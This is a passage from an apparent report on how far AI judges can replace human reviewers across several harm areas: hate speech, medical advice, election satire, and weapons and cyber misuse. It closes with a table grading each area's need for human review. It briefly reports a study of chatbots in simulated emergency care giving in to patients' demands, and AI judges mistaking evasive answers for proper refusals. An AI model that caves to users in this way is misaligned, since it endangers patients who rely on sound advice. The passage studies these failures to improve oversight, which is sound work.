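The chatbots also wrote a different answer in each language, so some of the labels should have differed. The figure therefore combines changes in the chatbots' behavior with mistakes by the AI judge. The judge agreed fairly well with bilingual annotators, which is better evidence of its reliability. This suggests the judge is useful for a first pass, but its labels still need checking.

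Native speakers who follow local politics and slang should check the AI's labels for abusive language. A fluent speaker who left the region ten years ago may not know what this year's insults mean. These reviewers should report new slurs, label a test set for each language, and audit random samples as well as the posts the AI labels with low confidence.

Dialects may be harder still, because a word can be an insult in one town and a greeting between friends in the next, and a dialect's speakers may write it in several ways. This is mostly a guess, since Pattnayak and Chowdhuri compared languages, not dialects.

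Keeping human review is also a weak safeguard where there were hardly any reviewers, as with Facebook's two Sinhala reviewers in 2018. A company may have to hire people there for the first time.

### Medical, legal and financial advice

AI judges can agree almost perfectly with doctors on a narrow medical question. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether chatbots in simulated emergency care gave in to patients' demands. Two physicians and a panel of three AI judges rated the same 95 conversations. The panel's majority vote on whether the chatbot gave in had kappas of 0.96 and 0.94 with the two physicians, whose kappa with each other was 0.94.

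The panel did worse on conversations in which the chatbot neither gave in nor properly refused. The two physicians labelled 5 and 10 conversations as this kind of "avoidance", while the panel labelled none. It counted 53 conversations as appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 47 and 42, so it probably mistook avoidance for proper refusal. A patient would notice the difference, because a doctor who declines to prescribe an antibiotic should explain why and say what to do if the fever gets worse.

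This resembles Gemini's trouble with missing warnings. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), which examines whether medical chatbot answers are complete, cites a study of 270 medical questions in which one AI judge matched human annotators on missing content 89% of the time. But the paper describes it as an open question whether an AI judge can match a clinician's judgment of what a free-form answer should include.

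Experts can make the AI judge's task easier. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* also cites research in which instructions written for a single question worked better than general ones. A model can check whether an answer asks if the patient takes blood thinners much more easily than it can judge whether the answer is complete. A pharmacist could write a short checklist for each common type of question, and an AI judge could apply it to a million answers. The pharmacist would then read a sample of the answers for omissions the checklist doesn't cover. This would be a much better use of an expert's time than comparing pairs of answers, without harming anyone.

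The same approach should work for law and finance, with professionals who know the rules of the user's country, but there is less evidence for these fields. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that judges disagreed about such advice, but did not establish which judges a lawyer or financial adviser would agree with. Before anyone writes a checklist, the company has to settle the policy question on which Haiku disagreed with the other judges.

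### Election falsehoods and satire

Adding more crowdworkers won't solve the problem of labeling satire. In Wang and colleagues' study of election posts, three models voting together identified on average 85% of the posts that most workers called speculation, but only 49% of those they called satire. The workers themselves hardly agreed about satire. Any two gave the same label 92% of the time, but only because satire was rare. Their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.16.

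Because people agreed so little with each other, the 49% reflects the labels as much as the models. A better test would be to ask the people who wrote the posts, or readers who know the account, whether the posts were jokes. For a platform, the safest solution may be to add a note that a post could be satire, because a mistaken note does much less damage than a mistaken removal.

Wang and colleagues' study doesn't measure how well AI detects lies about an election, because its labels describe how a post argues, such as whether it makes claims without evidence, rather than whether those claims are true. Five of its six models had also finished training before the posts were written. Without access to current information, a model can't verify that a county moved a polling place yesterday.

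AI can recognize new versions of a claim that fact-checkers have already examined, much as hash matching finds copies of a known image. Wang and colleagues cite a system built for this. New claims need a human fact-checker, preferably one who can call the election office. Fact-checkers should prioritize false statements about when, where or how to vote, because nobody can undo the damage after the polls close. Since labelers' politics can influence what they call speculation or hate speech, people with different political views should review the disputed cases.

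### Chemical, biological and cyber misuse

The argument for having human experts review weapons content relies on how bad a miss could be, because there is very little evidence about how well AI judges perform in this area. The agreement studies described so far cover hate speech, counseling, medicine and similar subjects, and none compared an AI judge with weapons experts.

A crowdworker without training in chemistry would add almost nothing here, because they can't tell a working procedure from a plausible but useless one and would have to guess from the tone of the answer. An AI judge may have far more knowledge of chemistry, but if it is closely related to the chatbot it checks, both may miss the same dangerous detail.

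Experts are most useful for setting limits and building the test set. A convincing test set needs hundreds of harmful examples, and in this field an expert has to verify every one. Experts should also review series of requests, because someone could split a dangerous project into several questions that each seem innocent. The number of reviewers should stay small, since the material could teach them something dangerous.

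Cyber misuse is easier than biological misuse to check without a person. A company can run suspicious code on an isolated computer and see whether it breaks into a test system, which is more reliable than a person's judgment of the code. A security researcher still has to decide what the test should include and whether the request came from someone defending a system or attacking one. Developers can't safely test instructions for a pathogen in the same way, so they depend more on expert judgment.

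A company can also decide model by model whether to call in experts, as Anthropic did when it tested Opus 5 for biological and chemical risks with automated methods alone. This reserves scarce experts for the models that need them most, as long as the automated tests correctly identify those models.

### Grading the categories

In the table, "high" means a person should decide individual cases. "Medium" means people should write the rules, label the test set and audit regularly, while AI handles individual cases. "Low" means an occasional audit is probably enough. The grades account for the likely injury to reviewers, so routine graphic violence is graded low. They are judgments, and a good study could change them where the evidence is thin.

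| Kind of harm | What AI can do alone | Who is needed, and for what | Need for human review | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence, routine | Label most items | Trained moderators, for possible news or war-crimes footage | Low | Thin for video |
| Credible threats | Flag them quickly | Trained moderators, to decide and alert police | High | Thin |
| Known child abuse images | Match and report copies | Authorized analysts, to confirm each file once | Low after that | Strong |
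| New child abuse images | Flag suspected files | Authorized analysts, to confirm them and add details for police | High | Thin on AI accuracy |
| Suicide and mental health | Catch open statements of intent | Clinicians, for ambiguous conversations | High for ambiguous cases | Thin, mostly simulated users |
| Hate speech in less-resourced languages | Make a first pass | Native speakers with local knowledge, for new slurs and audits | High for disputed posts, otherwise medium | Moderate for languages, thin for dialects |
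| Medical advice | Apply an expert's checklist | Clinicians, to write checklists and look for omissions | Medium | Moderate |
| Legal and financial advice | Apply an expert's checklist | Local professionals, to set the policy and write checklists | Medium | Thin |
| Election falsehoods | Find repeats of checked claims | Fact-checkers, for new claims | High near a vote | Thin |
| Satire | Suggest a label | Readers who know the account or the local politics | Medium | Moderate, but people disagree too |
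| Chemical and biological misuse | Screen out obvious requests | Weapons experts, for limits, test sets and borderline answers | High | Very thin |
| Cyber misuse | Test code in isolation | Security researchers, to design tests and judge intent | Medium | Very thin |
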